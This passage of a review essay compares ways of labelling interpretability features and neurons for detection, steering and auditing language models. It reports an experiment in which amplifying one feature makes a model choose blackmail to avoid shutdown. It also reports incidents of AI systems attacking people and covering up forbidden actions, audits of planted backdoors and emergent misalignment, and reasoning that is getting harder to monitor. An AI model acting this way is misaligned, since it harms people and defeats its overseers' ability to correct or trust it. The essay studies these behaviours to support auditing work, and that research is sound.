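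This is good evidence that experts can learn something from a concept nobody has labelled, but weaker evidence that they learned the concept the direction represents. Each grandmaster may have formed a different idea that led to similar moves, and those ideas are hard to compare without a label. Four people are also too few to show how well the method would work for other players.

### Known concepts and new ones

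The fields differ most in whether anyone had an independent list of answers.

| Field | Source of the names | Who or what checks them | Known concepts matched | Features with no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text | A language model | A language model, and five experts for 30 features | No reference list | The model labels them all |
| Proteins | Swiss-Prot, then a language model | The database, then a language model | 143 of 433 in a small model, 233 of 476 in a larger one | Descriptions by a language model, or hypotheses for later study |
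| Genomes | Existing annotations | The same annotations, and verified prophages | 26 of 55 with F1 above 0.7 | No label from the annotations |
| Images | A model that reads images | Usually another such model | No reference list for most features | Labels that predict activation poorly |
| Chess | Human chess terms | Known positions, and grandmasters' moves for new concepts | "Many", with no single count | Example positions in place of names |

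Reference annotations make labels easy to check, but a correct detection counts as a mistake if the database lacks that instance. Suppose a feature is active at exactly the 100 places where some motif occurs. If curators have recorded 60 of them, the feature's precision is 0.6, its recall is 1, and its F1 score is 0.75. If they have recorded only 30, the F1 score is 0.46, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the feature counts as unmatched even though it detects the motif perfectly.

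Gaps like this are common. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one leading database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, and that tools trained on such collections inherit their biases. Language models don't remove the bias, because they learned their vocabulary from the same literature.

When a feature activates where the reference has no matching label, the reference is sometimes incomplete. Simon and Zou found a feature for the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes. Every protein on which it was highly active had the motif annotated in Swiss-Prot, except one. InterPro, another database, confirmed that this protein also contains the motif. They found a similar gap for a type of protein-cutting enzyme. Neither case is a biological discovery, because both features matched known concepts and InterPro already had the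 missing information.

Features with no match have so far led mostly to unconfirmed suggestions. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat protein features that help predict a property but have no known function as possible signs of unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* identifies amino acids that may help small antibodies withstand heat, though experts still had to examine the features by hand to interpret them. Simon and Zou propose binding sites in several bacterial enzymes where the database records none, and say these need further validation.

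AlphaZero's concepts come closest to a confirmed case, because Schut and colleagues chose concepts that were absent from human games and people then learned to use them. Confirmation is unusually easy in chess because a strong program can evaluate a move within seconds. Confirming a proposed binding site requires a laboratory experiment, as would confirming most other protein features with no database match.

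## What labelled features are good for

Researchers can also judge a label by whether it helps with practical work. They have mainly tried using labelled features to detect a kind of content, steer what a model writes, and help an auditor find an unwanted behaviour. The activations can be used for these tasks without labels, so a label should be judged by how much it adds to the activations alone.

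### Detecting a kind of content

Suppose a company wants to find messages that ask for help with a cyberattack. It can run each message through a language model and record the activations, but a value of 7.3 on one neuron means nothing by itself. If people have already sorted a few thousand messages into harmful and harmless ones, the company can train a classifier to learn which activations matter, without needing labels for the neurons. If it has no sorted messages, it can instead search a list of neuron labels for "cyberattacks" and use the matching neuron as a detector.

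Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this with open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and J-lens readouts of what the neurons add to the output. The neurons then served as detectors without any training. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

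The comparison with the two kinds of search is more informative about labels, because those searches, like a labelled feature, need only a description of the target. A keyword search for "malware" misses a request that describes such a program without naming it, while a neuron may respond whether or not the request uses the word. The classifier's examples show where the people who sorted them drew the line between harmful and harmless, which a label can't do. A label also doesn't specify how high the activation must be before the company should act, and choosing that threshold well takes at least some sorted messages.

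Dictionary features have a less convincing record when sorted examples are available. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare studies of probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. In 2025, Gallifant and colleagues reported that classifiers using dictionary features of Gemma models did well compared with classifiers using the model's original activation at the last token of each text. The same year, Kantamneni and colleagues added a stronger baseline that used a weighted average of the original activations from the whole text. This reduced the apparent advantage of the dictionary features.

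A small example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose a dictionary feature has strengths of 0, 6, 0 and 0 on a text's four tokens. A classifier that uses the feature's highest strength anywhere in the text gets a 6. A classifier that uses only the last token's activation may get little information about the second token. The first classifier will probably perform better, but it might have done just as well with the original activation from the second token. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the choice of baseline can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies examined ways of combining tokens.

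A probe selects dictionary features by how well they separate the examples, and it would work equally well if the features had only index numbers, so these studies don't really test the labels. Labels help afterwards, when someone wants to know what the probe relies on. If a probe for abusive messages gives most weight to a feature labelled "mentions of nationality", it probably has a flaw that its accuracy on the test data doesn't show.

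A probe also needs a target. Lamsiyah and colleagues, citing Peng and colleagues (2025), note that a reusable set of features can support exploration beyond a predefined task. For example, a researcher might have two piles of customer complaints, one from people who later left and one from people who stayed. A probe could tell the piles apart without revealing how they differ. If the researcher instead compares how often each dictionary feature is active in each pile, the labels of the features with the largest differences form a list of possible explanations, including some the researcher would not have thought to test.

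This is the best argument for labels in text analysis. Labels can be valuable even if dictionaries do worse than trained classifiers in most comparisons, because those comparisons begin after somebody has decided what to look for. But the list contains only candidates. With tens of thousands of features, some will differ between the piles by chance, and a label that is too broad will suggest the wrong explanation, so the researcher has to check the candidates on new complaints.

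### Steering a model's output

A researcher who has examples can also steer a model without labels, usually by difference-in-means. If the average activation is (3, 1) on French texts and (1, 1) on other texts, the difference is (2, 0), and adding a multiple of it should push the model towards French. Lamsiyah and colleagues report results from CLaS-Bench, a 2026 test of control over the output language of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with differences between the original activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while steering with differences between dictionary features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap doesn't show that using the dictionary caused the lower score.

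The best-known comparison is a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), *AxBench*, which concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. A steering method receives a concept, such as baseball, and an unrelated instruction, such as a request for a poem. A language model then rates the steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on whether it follows the instruction, and on whether it includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

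score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A single 0 makes the score 0, so a fluent poem that never mentions baseball scores 0. Asking the model to include the concept worked much better than steering with dictionary features, and better than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.

The dictionary features in that comparison had labels from Neuronpedia, most of which describe what activates a feature. If a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about averages and percentages, the benchmark counts this as a steering failure, although the label may be at fault. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this possibility by labelling features differently.

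They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts with topics. For each dictionary feature of Gemma 2 9B, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They compared the predictions with the real tags, using a version of the F1 score that doesn't depend on how common a tag is. They then removed rare tags and features with little apparent influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and used each matching tag as the feature's label.

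To test the labels, Jørgensen and Hansen fixed each feature at strengths from 100 to 575 while the model answered 20 instructions. They used some of the instructions to choose the best strength for each feature and the others to score it. They report that the original benchmark had used one strength for all features. In several settings, the features now steered the model about as well as LoRA did in the benchmark's published results. The features still did worse than prompting overall, but the gap had mostly closed on the concept rating alone.

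Only part of the gain came from better labels. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to write about than a long Neuronpedia description. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their features with LoRA scores from the original benchmark, so LoRA didn't have the benefit of the easier concepts. The features they selected also steered better than random ones even under the old Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain came from choosing good features. This result doesn't help anyone who wants a concept outside the 50 best matches.

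Still, the experiment weakens the conclusion that dictionary features are poor at steering. When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the step that checks a feature's influence on the output, performance fell only modestly. Surprisingly, then, labels that describe what a feature responds to were also a fairly good guide to what it does, at least for common topics and carefully matched features.

Shone and Dunlap steered a model without using a dictionary. Their steering direction was the fixed list of weights through which a neuron acts on the residual stream. When they selected neurons with the help of descriptions, this steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Labels save the most work here, because a user can look up a direction for changing a behaviour without collecting examples or training anything.

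But prompting has the same advantage, and most people who want a poem about baseball are better off asking for one. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. They value it more as a test of labels, because if steering with a feature reliably makes the model write about the subject its label names, the label is probably at least partly right.

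### Helping an auditor

An auditor checking a model for unwanted behaviour often doesn't know what to look for. Prompts can reveal a fault only if they happen to trigger it, and training a classifier to detect the fault requires examples that nobody has found yet. Reading feature labels is one way to get a first idea of what might be wrong.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original version. This comparison alone gives a very long list of differences, but labels let an auditor see whether the changed neurons have anything in common, such as a connection to insecure code. Shone and Dunlap applied the method to models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes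 a model behave badly much more widely. A third group had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, in which a model is trained on another model's output that seems unrelated to the trait.

In these models, the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. This suggests that labels written for the original model can still be useful after fine-tuning. But the test was easier than many real audits, because each model had a planted flaw and the auditor could compare it with a version from before the flaw existed. No such version exists when a fault arises during the original training.

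Labels can help explain a fault that somebody has already noticed. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, an audit at Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to a feature labelled as refusal. When they turned the feature down, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. Without a label, the tracing would have shown only that one feature pushed the model away from the right answers. The label suggested that the model had the knowledge to answer correctly but was in effect refusing to give the right answers, which calls for a different remedy from a lack of knowledge.

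Auditors run into trouble when several features seem to deserve the same label. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives an example from a prompt that asks for the colour of grass. Two features were active on the word "green", had similar top-activating examples and promoted similar tokens. Turning down the first changed the answer from green to red, but turning down the second had no effect. The second feature was about hex codes, which represent colours on web pages. When the prompt asked for the hex code for green, turning down this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

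The two differed in the later features they were connected to. To rank these connections, the team combined the strength of each direct link with statistics on how often the two features are active together. This keeps a strong link from ranking highly if it joins features that never occur together in real text.

The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when the team turned it down. To identify that feature, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, with different information each time. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last, and random ordering averages 0.5. The last column converts the scores into the right feature's average place in a group of four.

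| Information about each feature | Score | Average place among four |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 | 2.4 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 | 2.3 |
| Examples and later features | 0.381 | 2.1 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.1 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Given only the evidence that most labels summarise, Opus did little better than chance, partly because the team had deliberately chosen features that this evidence could hardly distinguish. But auditors do meet groups of features that are this hard to tell apart. The same team found several features related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could prevent this by blackmailing the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather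 than discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model choose blackmail when the team amplified it.

An auditor who had chosen a feature because its label used the word "desperation" could easily have monitored the wrong one. The experiment also doesn't show that Haiku would ever raise the right feature to that level on its own. Written explanations of whole activations, such as those from natural language autoencoders, can also give auditors reasons for suspicion, and these need the same kind of follow-up.

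### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved towards this kind of practical work. For years its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has turned to research likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

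One reason is that developers can learn less than before from what models write. Much safety monitoring depends on reading a model's outputs and its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, monitors have to examine them.

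Another reason to label features is that many incidents need explaining. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced the decision. They also want to predict how training will shape the alignment of future models.

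These reasons are about urgency, and they don't imply that full decomposition is impossible. An investigator who has to explain one incident this month needs only the few features, out of millions, that mattered in it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measuring progress empirically.

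### Whether readable parts add up to an explanation

In October 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, raised a different objection to full decomposition. They argued that readable neurons were not enough to explain complex behaviour. Transluce had an unusual amount of experience with such neurons. Two years earlier, its paper *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Transluce also built a tool that lets people search and steer the model's neurons in ordinary language. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce also worked on the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues.

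In those circuits, even choosing one verb took about 200 neurons. If each neuron's label were right 95% of the time, about ten labels would be wrong at any given moment, and a reader would not know which. A few errors may do no harm when many neurons each contribute a little, but a cover-up can extend over thousands of tokens, with each step depending on earlier ones. inneratom-ai counted 286,000 neurons per token for the largest Gemma 3 model, so a 1,000-token passage involves 286 million activations, and someone still has to work out which of them belong to the same plan.

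Supporters of full decomposition can reply that researchers are giving up just as the prospects have improved. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable, and that judgement now looks too pessimistic. Cammarata reports results similar to those Tigges and colleagues found in one recent model, but in models with trillions of parameters. He also proposes that AI agents study neurons and circuits directly, running experiments on a scale that no human team could manage. On this view, researchers faced with 286 million activations should automate the reading instead of giving it up.

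The better argument for completeness is that a partial list can't show that something is absent. If an auditor searches a dictionary for features related to deception and finds none, the model may have no such feature, or the dictionary may have missed it, just as the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet missed many London boroughs. A search through well-labelled neurons has no such gap in the MLP blocks, because every neuron can be inspected, but it leaves out what the attention blocks do. Tools for near-term use are also most reliable for the dangers their builders had in mind, while a fuller account of the network might reveal a danger that nobody had thought to monitor.

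Practical work also depends on earlier decomposition more than the contrast between the two programmes suggests. Shone and Dunlap could select neurons by description only because ways to describe neurons in bulk already existed, and Goel, Kauvar and Turner could compare features related to desperation only because a dictionary contained them. Practical projects have also exposed faults in labels that a detection score would not, such as two "green" features with different functions. Models with planted flaws would allow a direct comparison of the two programmes, with one group of auditors using targeted tools and another using a full set of labelled neurons and agents to search it. The most informative flaws would be those the targeted tools were not designed to find.
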